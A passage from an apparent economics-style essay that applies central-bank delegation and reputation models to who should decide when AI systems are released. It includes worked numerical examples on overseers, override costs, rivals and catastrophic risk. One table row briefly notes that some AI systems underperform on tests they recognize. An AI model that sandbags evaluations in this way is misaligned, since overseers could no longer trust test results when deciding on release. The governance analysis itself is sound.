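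A published mandate is not enough if the developer can privately change the overseer's incentives. Rotondi cites a warning by Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for the penalty on inflation. A developer could similarly give the overseer a bonus for launches or shares that rise in value when a product ships. Outsiders therefore need to know how the overseer is paid as well as what powers the overseer has.

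Some economists have argued that moving the commitment problem from policy to the terms of delegation can help if those terms are easier to observe. In models by Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine and by Berthold Herrendorf, the public cannot fully monitor policy but does see the terms of delegation, so the government can commit itself. Jensen objected that this result depends on the transparency the models assume. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but the assumption suits AI releases quite well. Hardly anyone outside a developer can tell whether a release was too early, but many people would notice an amended charter or a dismissed overseer.

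The penalty for a visible override depends on who reacts to it. Lohmann observes that Rogoff treated the political cost of overriding a monetary institution as infinite, while the economist Adam Posen treated it as zero. She places it in between and calls it an audience cost, because it arises when people notice and react. For a developer, the audience might be its customers, staff and regulators. If none of them would leave or act after an override, publishing the override would achieve little.

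### Overriding at a price

In a 1992 model, Susanne Lohmann let the government override its central banker, but only at a fixed cost. In the release model, let $x_d$ be how early the overseer would release and $x_p$ how early the developer's leadership would. Leadership overrides when

$$(1+w)(x_d - x_p)^2 > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of overriding. The left side is what leadership loses by accepting the overseer's date. An overseer who foresees an override makes a concession just large enough to prevent it.

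The best overseer in the worked model has a risk weight of 3.24. If $c$ is 1, then after bad luck of size 2, such as the loss of several large customers, leadership would release 1.66 ahead of plan and the overseer would prefer 0.78. The overseer gives way and releases 0.95 ahead of plan. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the overseer gives way like this in about 9 per cent of releases, and the override clause reduces the average loss only from 1.73 to 1.72. The clause is worth more where extreme events are more common than the normal distribution implies. But if $c$ is below about 0.3, the overseer has to give way even when nothing unusual has happened.

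A developer could make overrides harder by requiring a unanimous board vote and published reasons, or more expensive by placing money in escrow that it forfeits if it overrides the overseer. A fixed sum soon becomes too small to deter a growing company. A forfeit of 50 million dollars may deter a developer that earns 100 million a month, but not one that earns 2 billion.

Another weakness is that a company's emergencies are often commercial. A rival's launch can push leadership towards early release as strongly as a need to defend hospitals from hackers, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The model also predicts that overrides will be rare, because the overseer concedes before leadership has to override it. A record with few overrides could mean that leadership respects the overseer or that the overseer has learned not to resist. If the overseer had to file a recommendation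 before hearing leadership's view, outsiders could compare it with the final ruling.

### Charging for earliness

Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 to change the central banker's incentives with a contract instead of choosing a banker with unusual preferences. Suppose the overseer shares the developer's objective, including its risk weight, but pays a charge $t$ for each unit of earliness. The overseer then minimizes

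$$wx^2 + (x - x^e + \varepsilon - k)^2 + tx$$

and chooses

$$x = \frac{x^e + k - t/2 - \varepsilon}{1+w}$$

A charge of $t = 2k$ cancels the desired advantage. Outsiders then expect no earliness on average, the release comes at $x = -\varepsilon/(1+w)$, and the average loss is 1.5, the same as under full commitment. Unlike extra strictness, the charge does not change the response to shocks, because it is the same for each extra week.

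The result depends on setting the charge correctly. If the designers assume that $k$ is 1 when it is 2, a bias of 1 remains, as large as the one they meant to remove. If $k$ is 0.5, releases come late on average. The charge also requires a measure of earliness, which nobody publishes.

Enforcing the charge is harder still. In the case Jensen analysed, leadership collects the charge and so can waive it on release day. A developer could instead promise its customers a rebate for every month of testing it skips. The customers would then hold the right to the money, so the developer couldn't cancel the rebate alone. But some customers might waive it, because they want the product sooner and would not bear most of the harm from a failure.

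### Targets and caps

Lars Svensson showed in 1997 that an inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract. The government gives the central bank a target below the rate it wants, and the bank's temptation brings inflation back up to the desired rate. For releases, an overseer with the developer's own risk weight would have an official target date $k/w$ later than the sound plan. Temptation would make the release earlier by the same amount, so on average it would come on the right date. But the overseer would miss its target almost every time, which critics could treat as failure and leadership could use as grounds to dismiss the overseer.

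Setting a cap requires less knowledge of the developer's circumstances. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a central bank that knows more about the economy than anyone else and could exaggerate a crisis to excuse inflation. In their solution, society caps inflation and lets the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should leave the bank less discretion when the temptation to inflate is strong and the bank's private knowledge matters little, and no discretion in extreme cases.

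When $w = k = 1$ and the shocks in the release model are normally distributed with variance 1, the best cap lets the developer release at most about 0.2 ahead of plan. The average loss is then 1.84, compared with 2.0 under a rigid date and 1.73 under the best overseer. The overseer must see the shock to achieve 1.73, but a cap works even if only the developer sees it.

A release policy could limit how early a system is released by requiring that outside testers have it for at least six weeks before general access. The developer might then hand over an unfinished version to start the six weeks sooner, so the rule would have to say which changes restart the period. The overseer may also need a limit on delay. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* examines voters who know neither the future circumstances nor what their next politician will want, and finds that they should set both a floor and a cap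 and let the politician choose between them. For an AI overseer, the second limit would be a date by which it must approve the release or name the test that the system failed.

### Terms, budgets and dismissal

Central bank laws usually protect the decision-makers as well as their decisions. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it holds, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. These rules make a sudden override harder, but they don't make the arrangement permanent. Parliament can still amend the Bank of England's framework, as Bailey (2026) stresses in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, but it has to do so openly, through legislation.

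*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes similar protections inside AI companies. Its main case is OpenAI, whose chief executive at the time appointed the internal safety group after consulting the board. The group's members served for a year and had no protection from removal, yet the board relied on them for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo recommends that the board ratify appointments, protect members from removal and set aside funds that don't depend on the company's growth.

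These changes would make it harder for a chief executive to remove an overseer before a launch, but they would do less to protect the board itself from a challenge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days he had returned and the company had a new board. Caputo accepts that institutions alone may not be enough and that companies would still need outside regulation. His proposal also adds friction to every decision, including those where the safety team is wrong.

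Rules that protect an overseer from removal also protect a badly chosen one. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) ask whether governments want suitably strict central bankers, and model a government that chooses its central banker to improve its chances of re-election. A chief executive who picks the overseer may likewise not want a suitably strict one. If the appointee seldom objects, a ten-year term would keep release decisions with an overseer who is too lenient.

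### A proposal modelled on bank capital rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar scheme for systems that AI companies use internally, and suggests later extending it to public releases. The scheme aims to tighten safeguards automatically as risk grows, so that fewer decisions depend on what leadership wants at the time.

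The scheme uses three measures. The first multiplies a system's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. The second counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The third rates how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. A worse result on any of them leads to more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment.

Mehta gives each hour of testing a weight of 1 if testers have full access to the system's internals and 0.2 if they can use only its ordinary interface. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours through the interface count the same as 200 hours with full access, so a developer couldn't make up for restricted access with a long but shallow test. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, and nobody has shown that they track the chance of finding a dangerous flaw.

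Requirements would also rise when capabilities advance quickly across the industry and fall when progress slows, making the rules stricter when companies are probably under the greatest pressure to race. A public index would guide these changes. The coordinator could depart from it but would have to explain why in public, which resembles an override that is discouraged by public exposure.

Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks gamed their own estimates of risk. Part of Basel's response was a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits, but he admits that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, no market that constantly reprices a company's risk and no lender of last resort. The scheme could therefore produce precise-looking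 numbers that give people unjustified confidence. Its emphasis on acting before a failure seems sound, but its measures need trials before any release depends on them.

### Tucker's tests for unelected bodies

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone does not justify giving power to officials whom voters cannot remove, because experts can advise elected politicians without deciding for them. By this reasoning, knowing more than ministers would qualify an AI safety board to advise them, but the board could justifiably make decisions only if ministers, or the companies they supervise, could not otherwise keep to a policy that the public supports.

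Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven tests from Tucker's 2018 book, *Unelected Power*. The table applies them to a public body with power over AI releases. The judgements in the right-hand column are not Tucker's.

| Tucker's test | A public gate for AI releases |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Possible for a named danger, such as help with biological weapons; much harder for "safe AI" |
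| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major cost | Likely for preventing mass casualties, doubtful for how fast AI should advance |
| Government has trouble committing to a settled policy | Likely, since an early release can bring quick economic or military gains |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Uncertain, because some systems underperform on tests they recognize |
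| The body makes no big choices about distribution or values | Doubtful if it decides which companies or countries get access first |
| The legislature can supervise it | Depends on access to evidence that developers hold |
| Officials care about public and professional esteem | Plausible, but weaker if most of their next jobs are at developers |

A body with a narrow mandate to check for a few severe dangers comes much closer to passing these tests than one that weighs all the benefits and harms of a release. Monitoring is a further difficulty. Money and Banking finds the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability harder to monitor than its work on inflation, partly because the evidence concerns individual banks and is confidential, and a release gate would have the same problem.

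Tucker (2020) argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that economists often assume somebody will follow a rule without explaining why. His answer is that officials keep to a mandate if they value the esteem of the public and their peers more than popularity or their next job. This also puts a limit on secrecy, because people can award that esteem only if they can see whether the officials met the objective. For the same reason, a vague mandate hardly commits anyone.

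Tucker's advice on design applies to Caputo's internal overseer, although the tests of democratic legitimacy don't apply directly because the overseer is not a public body. Tucker wants long, staggered terms and appointments that no single politician controls, and Caputo's removal protection and board ratification serve similar purposes. Tucker also wants the law to spell out any power of override, and wants the legislature and the public to be able to see when it is used. Caputo has no such rule for the board, but one would be easy to add.

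Mehta's scheme does better on measurable objectives, but its safeguard against abuse could shorten the delegation. He worries that a government could use the coordinator to coerce developers or spy on them, so he proposes that the coordinator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. This also gives developers a known date on which to lobby for ending the scheme.

*Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence* (Garicano, 2026) gives a reason to accept some of that risk. The European Central Bank has strong legal independence and a narrow mandate, yet it kept making emergency loans to banks for about a decade and began tilting its bond purchases towards companies with better climate records. Garicano would set an expiry date for every emergency tool and limit the bank's tools as well as its mandate. An AI overseer's power to stop a release on unforeseen grounds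 could likewise lapse after a few months unless the legislature extended it, while its power to enforce the published tests continued.

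## Reputation as a commitment, and what strictness does to it

A developer may keep its promises without an overseer if it would lose more in future trust by breaking them than it would gain on release day. Robert Barro and David Gordon explained such reputations by the fear of punishment, which is that people stop believing the decision-maker for a while after a breach. David Backus and Edward Driffill explained them by uncertainty, because people can't tell a strict decision-maker from one who is only behaving strictly for now. Both explanations suggest that reputation can partly replace a strict overseer, and the first also implies that a strict overseer can weaken reputation.

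### Lost trust as a punishment

Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) repeats the one-period inflation game every period. With both weights again set to 1, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 0.5. People then expect high inflation for one period before they trust the government again, and the government loses 0.5 in that period.

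How much the later loss matters depends on the discount factor $d$, the weight the government gives to the next period relative to this one. Since $d$ is below 1, the loss from breaking a promise of zero inflation is always smaller than the gain, so the government can't keep that promise. The lowest inflation rate it can promise and then stick to, for fear of losing trust, is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. This is 0.05 when $d$ is 0.9 and 0.33 when $d$ is 0.5, compared with 1 under discretion.

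Nobody has to organize this punishment or give anything up to carry it out. Once people expect high inflation, the government's best choice is to produce it, so wage-setters who expect it are forecasting correctly. Customers who take on a second supplier after a broken release promise would likewise be protecting themselves. Whether AI companies' customers have behaved this way is an empirical question.

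### The release model with a future

The same punishment can be added to the model of early release. The calculation is an illustration, with invented numbers and, at first, no shocks. If the developer promises no early release and outsiders believe it, its best breach is to release $k/(1+w)$ ahead of plan, where $k$ is the advantage it wants and $w$ its risk weight. This lowers its loss by

$$\frac{k^2}{1+w}$$

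At the next release outsiders expect the full early-release bias of $k/w$, and this costs the developer $k^2/w$. It keeps the promise only if the discounted cost is at least as large as the gain, which requires

$$d \ge \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If $w$ and $k$ are both 1, the developer gains 0.5 by breaking its promise and loses 1 later, so it keeps the promise if $d$ is at least 0.5. Unlike Barro and Gordon's government, this developer can keep a promise of zero, because each extra week of surprise is worth less to it than the one before.

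An overseer with a risk weight $v$ of 3.24, the best value in the one-period model with shocks, gains only 0.24 from a breach, about half as much as the developer. But the overseer also loses only 0.31 at the next release, less than a third of the developer's loss, because outsiders who distrust a strict overseer still don't expect a very early release. The threshold rises to 0.76, for the same reason that it rose under Jensen's partly secure delegation.

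Below the threshold, outsiders can still believe a promise of slightly early release. The least earliness that a developer can sustain is

$$\frac{k\,[w - d(1+w)]}{w\,[w + d(1+w)]}$$

and the overseer's figure has $v$ in place of $w$.

| Discount factor $d$ | Developer decides ($w = 1$) | Overseer decides ($v = 3.24$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
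| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Strictness helps most when $d$ is low, meaning that the future counts for little. Above a $d$ of about 0.42, the strict overseer releases slightly earlier on average than the developer would alone, and above 0.76 both keep to the plan.

This reversal depends on the form of the loss. In Barro and Gordon's version, each extra point of surprise inflation is worth the same, so a stricter delegate's temptation and punishment shrink in the same proportion and the threshold stays put. Strictness then lowers inflation at every $d$ below 1. A developer probably gains less from the tenth week of surprise than from the first, which favours the version with the reversal, but nobody has measured this.

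### Reputation in place of strictness

Releasing 0.04 ahead of plan on average does almost no harm. A strict overseer does more harm to a trustworthy developer by responding poorly to shocks. If outsiders can see the shocks, adding them back to the model doesn't change the thresholds, because a shock moves the promised date and the most tempting date by the same amount. The next table gives the developer's average loss when $w$, $k$ and the variance of the shocks are all 1.

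| $d$ | Developer alone | Overseer with $v = 3.24$ | Best overseer | Best $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 2.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The best overseer becomes more lenient as reputation improves. Once $d$ reaches 0.3, an overseer chosen without regard to reputation leaves the developer worse off than having no overseer. So by the developer's own standards, strictness matters most for companies with little trust to lose.

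Frantianni and Huang (1995), in *Central bank reputation and conservativeness*, reach a similar conclusion for a central bank that has private information. They prove that reputation is a substitute for strictness, and use this to explain why a trusted bank such as Germany's Bundesbank could miss its monetary targets more often than less trusted banks. They also find that the public always gains from a strict central banker unless reputation works perfectly. The result differs slightly in the release model. When $d$ is between about 0.31 and 0.5, the developer does best with an overseer slightly more lenient than itself, because leniency makes the punishment for a breach more severe. The gain is less than 0.01, which is too small to justify appointing a lenient overseer, and the public gives harm more weight than the developer does.

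### How long outsiders withhold trust

The analysis so far assumes that a broken promise loses outsiders' trust for one period. If outsiders never trusted the developer again, its threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the strict overseer's from 0.76 to 0.43. If the developer could restore trust immediately, no promise would hold. Barro and Gordon admit that their theory can't determine how long the punishment lasts, or therefore how much inflation a reputation prevents.

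In *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, Rogoff (1986) objects to relying on reputation mainly because people could coordinate on any of a range of inflation rates, even with the length of the punishment fixed, and he sees no convincing reason for them to settle on a good one. The theory allows a wider range of outcomes if people respond to a breach by expecting inflation even higher than the discretionary rate, though he doesn't find such severe punishments plausible. He concludes that a theory of repeated play replaces the problem of cooperation with a problem of coordination.

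This objection applies with some force to AI developers. Wage-setters all watch one published inflation rate, whereas a developer's customers, staff and regulators watch different things. If customers would forgive a release three weeks early and regulators would not, the developer can't predict the consequences of a breach, and neither group can be sure the other will react. A published release date, with stated conditions for changing it, gives all of them the same event to react to, though it doesn't ensure that they will.

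A promise is also easier to believe if it isn't too ambitious. Kostadinov and Roldán (2024) model a government that chooses which inflation targets to announce when it can't fully control inflation and the public is unsure whether it is committed to the targets. The government loses reputation faster when its promises are more tempting to break, so it does best to announce a gradual fall in inflation, even if it starts with almost no reputation. Similarly, a developer that has so far tested for two months might gain more trust by promising three months of testing for the next system than by promising twelve.

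### Not knowing who decides

If everyone knows which release will be the last, the threat of lost trust cannot hold the developer to its promise. The developer will break the promise at the last release, since nobody can punish it afterwards. Outsiders will therefore expect early release then, whatever the developer has done before. This means a breach at the second-last release also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release. As Rogoff points out, any fixed end has this effect if the one-period game has only one possible outcome, as the release model does.

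Uncertainty about the decision-maker can prevent this collapse. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, apply a theory that David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed for repeated games. The public thinks the government may be one that never inflates, and an ordinary government can benefit from imitating that type. Backus and Driffill find that the resulting policy is better than discretionary policy that ignores reputation.

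Suppose two releases remain, $d$ is 0.9, and outsiders think there is a one in five chance that the decision-maker never releases early. It is actually an ordinary developer with $w$ and $k$ equal to 1. Breaking the first promise would gain it 0.5 but show outsiders that it isn't strict, and its loss at the last release would then be 2. If it keeps the promise, outsiders learn nothing, because a strict decision-maker would have done the same. They then expect the last release to be 0.67 ahead of plan. The developer makes it 0.83 ahead, and its loss is 1.39. Keeping the first promise therefore reduces its later loss by 0.61, which is worth 0.55 today. This is more than the 0.5 it would gain by breaking that promise, so it keeps the first promise and breaks the second.

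If the chance of a strict type were below about 18 per cent, the developer might break even the first promise. In Backus and Driffill's companion paper, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), both the government and the public randomize their choices and learn about each other until the uncertainty is gone. A new government that truly intends to keep inflation low is not fully believed at first.

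As the example shows, a developer can build a clean record on ordinary releases because that record will be most valuable when the developer finally breaks a promise. The record therefore gives outsiders good evidence that the developer valued its reputation at the time, but much weaker evidence of how it will treat a release after which it no longer needs that reputation.

The theory's results also depend on what "strict" means. Rogoff notes that they change if the strict type is someone who dislikes inflation more than usual but can choose freely, instead of a "robot" that never inflates. A government strongly tempted to inflate may then find that imitating the strict type means giving up too much. The economist John Vickers showed that a strict type might set itself apart by pushing inflation unusually low for a time. A strict overseer could do the same by holding its first few systems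 longer than their tests required. Outsiders would learn that the overseer was strict, but users would have to wait longer for those systems.

Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera (2025), in *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation*, find a related drawback in a model where the public trusts the long-run inflation target but doesn't know how strongly the central bank will respond to shocks. Each strong response makes the bank look stricter, which holds down expected inflation when the next shock arrives. The bank therefore does best by responding more strongly than it would if it ignored its reputation. A bank that already looks very strict can raise interest rates by less than people expect.

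Following that policy requires the bank to track what people think of it. Caravello and colleagues show that a simpler arrangement comes close to the same policy, which is to appoint somebody stricter who takes each decision on its merits and ignores reputation. The two policies differ noticeably only after large shocks, which are rare. This is reassuring for ordinary AI releases, but less so for exceptional ones.

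Committees are another way to deal with unknown types. Sibert and Mihov find that when nobody knows which central bankers are strict, an independent committee does better than an opportunist with discretion and, under a wide range of assumptions, better than a fixed rule of zero inflation. A developer that can't reliably identify a strict overseer might therefore prefer to appoint several people.

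### When the future may not come

The developer may not expect another release. The weight it puts on the future is then $d$ multiplied by the chance that the game continues. If $d$ is 0.9 and there is an even chance of another release, that weight is only 0.45, and the promise fails in the one-period punishment model.

A decisive lead could have this effect. A developer that believes its next system will put it permanently ahead will see no further need for customers to trust its promises, because it expects them to have nowhere else to go. This belief governs its choice even if it is wrong. Near-bankruptcy has the same effect for the opposite reason. In Barro and Gordon's model, the discount factor can fall during a war, and inflation is then high because low inflation is no longer credible.

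A catastrophe could also leave nobody to withdraw trust. If an early release has a one in five chance of ending the company or its market, a $d$ of 0.6 falls to 0.48, just too low for the promise to hold. A developer that wants to survive has a separate reason to take care, but that reason is part of its risk weight $w$ and doesn't depend on its reputation.

Staff turnover shortens the horizon of individual decision-makers. If an executive has a one in five chance of leaving before the next release and doesn't care what happens after that, $d$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72. That still meets the developer's threshold of 0.5 but not the strict overseer's 0.76, so a strict overseer on a short term has less reason to protect a reputation than one who expects to stay. The company's owners still bear the loss of trust after the executive leaves, and shares that the executive can't sell for some years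 would give the executive a reason to care about that loss too. Rogoff finds that reputation can survive even when policymakers heavily discount what happens after their term.

*Monetary Policy Committees* (Sibert, 1999) studies how collective and individual reputations form together. A committee can outlast its members, so outsiders who know its record but not how each member voted can't tell whether the people responsible for that record are still there. A developer that replaces half of its safety board may therefore keep a good reputation that the new members did not earn.

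Present bias weakens reputation similarly. Baddeley multiplies the future punishment by the present-bias factor $\beta$ but leaves today's temptation unchanged. With a $\beta$ of 0.7, the developer needs an ordinary discount factor of at least 0.71 to keep its promise. A present-biased overseer with a $v$ of 3.24 would need a discount factor above 1, so losing trust for one period could never make it keep to the planned date.

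One reply is that AI developers release often and so have a great deal to lose. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and releases every three months has a $d$ of about 0.97 from one release to the next. Even if it thought each release had a one in ten chance of being its last, its effective $d$ would be 0.88, well above both thresholds.

This reply is strong for routine releases, though it depends partly on how one counts periods. Barro and Gordon define a period as the time over which the policymaker benefits from a breach. If customers sign for a year, a developer can profit from their misplaced trust for a year, so the relevant $d$ is 0.9 however many systems it releases during that year.

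The reply is weaker when one release matters much more than the rest, because a developer that has kept its promise through many ordinary releases may still break it for that one. With $d$ at 0.9, the threat of losing trust for one period stops the developer from breaking its promise only if the advantage it wants is at most 1.3 times the usual one. The threat of losing trust permanently works up to 4.2 times the usual advantage, and up to 8.7 times if the developer really does stake its whole reputation every three months.

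A strict overseer is most useful when the threat of losing trust doesn't prevent early release. Suppose the advantage is five times the usual one and $d$ is 0.9, so that even permanent loss of trust deters neither the developer nor the overseer. The developer alone would release 2.5 ahead of plan, and the overseer 1.2. The overseer's risk weight has this effect even when there is no future trust to protect, provided that leadership doesn't override the ruling.

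### Breaches that outsiders can't see

Reputation deters only the breaches that people notice. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* argues that if the political pressures on a central bank are public, later decision-makers can recognize a departure from its assigned inflation rate and punish it. In the release model, the chance of detection multiplies $d$ just as the chance of another release does. With $d$ at 0.9, outsiders must detect at least 56 per cent of breaches to hold the developer to its promise, and at least 85 per cent to hold the strict overseer to the same promise.

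Breaches are hard to detect because a justified early release looks like a broken promise. Suppose outsiders see the release date but not the shock, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and $w$ and $k$ are both 1. Their best way to tell the two cases apart is to withdraw trust whenever a release is more than 0.25 ahead of plan. They then catch 69 per cent of breaches, but they also punish an honest developer for 31 per cent of its releases. The difference of 38 percentage points is too small for one period of lost trust to deter a breach, however patient the developer is.

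Longer punishments would deter more breaches, but an honest developer would suffer them too. The economist Matthew Canzoneri, whose model Rogoff describes, found that when a central bank has private information, the economy must occasionally go through periods of high inflation to keep the bank honest. Similarly, a developer would sometimes lose customers after sound releases. A public record of the test results and commercial events behind each release date would reduce these mistaken punishments, if outsiders could trust it.

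A developer's reputation is also hard to judge when failures are rare. If each of fifty reckless releases carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there is a 61 per cent chance that none goes wrong. If none does, outsiders who judge the developer only by its accidents would trust it as much as a careful one. They also need to see whether it completed the tests it promised.

### When reputation makes an overseer too cautious

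An overseer may not gain reputation by judging well. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who sees private evidence and recommends either a risky option or a safe one. The outcome is visible only if the risky option goes ahead. After a safe recommendation, nobody learns whether the risky option would have succeeded, and the expert's reputation stays the same.

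Let $S$ be what the expert gains in standing from a visible success and $F$ what it loses from a visible failure. It recommends the risky option only if the chance of success is at least

$$\frac{F}{S+F}$$

Suppose an AI overseer gains 2 from a successful release and loses 6 from a failed one. It approves a release only if it is at least 75 per cent sure of success. If a more respected overseer gains only 1 and loses 9, it requires 90 per cent. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that caution rises with reputation if the penalty for failure grows enough relative to the reward for success. Experts with a high reputation then recommend risky actions less often but succeed more often when they do. If success is stronger evidence of ability at high reputation than at low, the result reverses.

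A 90 per cent standard would be far too low for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon and needlessly high for a spelling tool. The problem is that the overseer's standard depends on its career rather than on what is at stake for users and the public.

A bonus paid only after success lowers the standard. In the first example, a bonus worth 4 reduces it from 75 to 50 per cent. Giving an overseer such a bonus would be dangerous because it would recreate the developer's interest in launching. Adding a second committee that blocks some approved releases doesn't change the overseer's standard in Lukyanov and Vlasova's basic model, but it reduces the number of releases and therefore the evidence for judging the overseer.

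Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, shows that career concerns don't by themselves make respected experts more cautious. If successes and failures are equally visible and the safe option reveals nothing about ability, the effect depends on how the value of a reputation changes as it grows. When each improvement is worth the same, reputation has no effect on caution. In that case, making failures more visible encourages respected experts to take more risk. His example is a journal that agrees to publish a study before the results are known, so a scientist whose experiment finds nothing still gets a publication.

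That example doesn't carry over directly to AI companies. In Lukyanov's model, an expert gets no career value from a failure that drops off the record, much as a scientist gets none from an unpublished study. But a company that conceals a failed release usually keeps the reputation it had. If outsiders draw no conclusions from the company's silence, hidden failures make its overseer less cautious. In the example with a gain of 2 and a loss of 6, hiding half of failures lowers the standard from 75 to 60 per cent, and hiding nine in ten lowers it to 23 per cent. An overseer could therefore be too strict about failures that would make the news and too lenient about those that only the company would discover.

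## What happens when rivals respond

The single-developer model treats a rival's launch as a chance event. In practice, a rival can see that a developer has appointed a strict overseer and may change its plans in response. If the rival slows down too, the overseer does more good than the model implies. If the rival speeds up, the developer loses customers and the public gains little.

### Choosing a delegate with rivals in mind

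An owner can gain by handing decisions to someone with different aims, because rivals will react to that person. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed this for firms' owners and managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, rivals cut back if they are sure a firm will produce a lot, so owners do best to reward managers for sales as well as profit. When firms compete on price, rivals charge more if a firm sets a high price, so owners want a manager who cares less about sales than they do.

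When one developer delays its release, its rival could either delay too or hurry. If customers compare both systems and each developer mainly fears falling behind, the rival loses less by waiting, so it also delays. If customers instead take whichever system arrives first and stay with it, the delay leaves more customers for the rival to win by releasing sooner, so it hurries.

Two invented examples show the difference. Let $x$ be how many months early a developer releases and $y$ how many months early its rival does. When rivals answer caution with caution, the developer's payoff is

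$$10 + 2x - x^2 + xy - 4y$$

and when they answer it with speed, the payoff is

$$6x - x^2 - xy$$

The rival's payoff has the same form. The term $x^2$ is the harm from skipped testing, and the developer gives it a risk weight of 1. The table compares a strict overseer, with a weight of 1.75, and a bold delegate, with a weight of 0.75. A developer acting alone does best with the strict overseer if rivals respond to caution by becoming more cautious, and with the bold delegate if they respond by speeding up. Each pair of numbers lists the developer first and its rival second.

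| Who decides | Months early (caution met with caution) | Payoffs | Months early (caution met with speed) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Strict overseer at one developer | 1 and 1.5 | 6.5 and 8.25 | 1 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 6.25 |
| Bold delegate at one developer | 3 and 2.5 | 4.5 and 4.25 | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 and 2.25 |
| Strict overseers at both | 0.8 and 0.8 | 8.4 and 8.4 | 1.33 and 1.33 | 4.44 and 4.44 |
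| Bold delegates at both | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 2.88 and 2.88 |

When rivals respond to caution by being more cautious themselves, a developer gains from a strict overseer even if its rival doesn't appoint one. But the rival gains more, so each developer would prefer the other to appoint one first. The developer gains only if the rival knows about the overseer. Otherwise the rival still releases two months early, and the developer's payoff falls from 6 to 5.27.

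When a rival responds to caution by speeding up, the same strict overseer lowers the developer's payoff by 1.5 and raises the rival's by 2.25. The developer would do better with a bold delegate, but if both developers appoint one, both do worse than if neither had appointed anyone. Both do slightly better if they each appoint a strict overseer. However, neither wants to go first, and a rival that sees the other appoint one gets a higher payoff by not following.

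These examples leave out time inconsistency. A developer whose customers act on its promises still has a reason to choose a stricter overseer, which is to reduce its bias toward early release. If its rivals respond to caution by releasing sooner, it also has a competing reason to choose a bolder one, and the best overseer may be no stricter than the developer itself.

### When a disaster would hit every developer

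*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that developers won't slow down, however bad the possible disaster, if it would hit all of them equally. The paper models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything.

Suppose the first developer to release wins 100 if no disaster follows, and the other gets nothing. Whoever releases, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. A developer that releases first has an expected payoff of −230. If it waits, its rival releases and its expected payoff is −300. So it releases, although both would be better off if neither did. A larger disaster would not change this choice, because the developer faces the same expected loss from disaster whoever releases. If each stood to lose 10,000, the payoffs would be −2,930 and −3,000, and releasing first would still be better by 70.

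This is a problem for delegation, because an overseer who fears the disaster ten times as much as the developer does would make the same choice. Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the developer that causes a disaster pay for it. In his two-player model, a liability of twice the shared cost is enough. Nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed everything, but Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers, because the same failures can also cause smaller disasters. That argument is persuasive only if the smaller disasters are likely enough to worry the developer.

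The cancellation also holds only if waiting does not affect the risk. If the developer's delay gave researchers time to make the rival's release safer, and the risk fell below 23 per cent, waiting would be the better choice. For a disaster with a loss of 10,000, a fall to just below 29.3 per cent would be enough. When waiting can reduce the risk, the size of the disaster matters a great deal, and so does having an overseer who takes it seriously. Tan's result is therefore most convincing late in a race, when a rival is ready to release and would do nothing with the extra time.

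### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Developers respond differently when each pays for failures of its own system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers that can each release now or test for a period and release later. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one without further harm. Tests never raise a false alarm but may miss a danger. If both developers release at the same time, they share the market and each bears half the liability it would bear alone.

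With perfect tests, releasing early teaches the developers nothing they couldn't learn by waiting. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a system is unsafe and $L$ the developer's liability if it is, measured against a profit of 1 from a safe system. On its own, an early release is worth

$$E = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L$$

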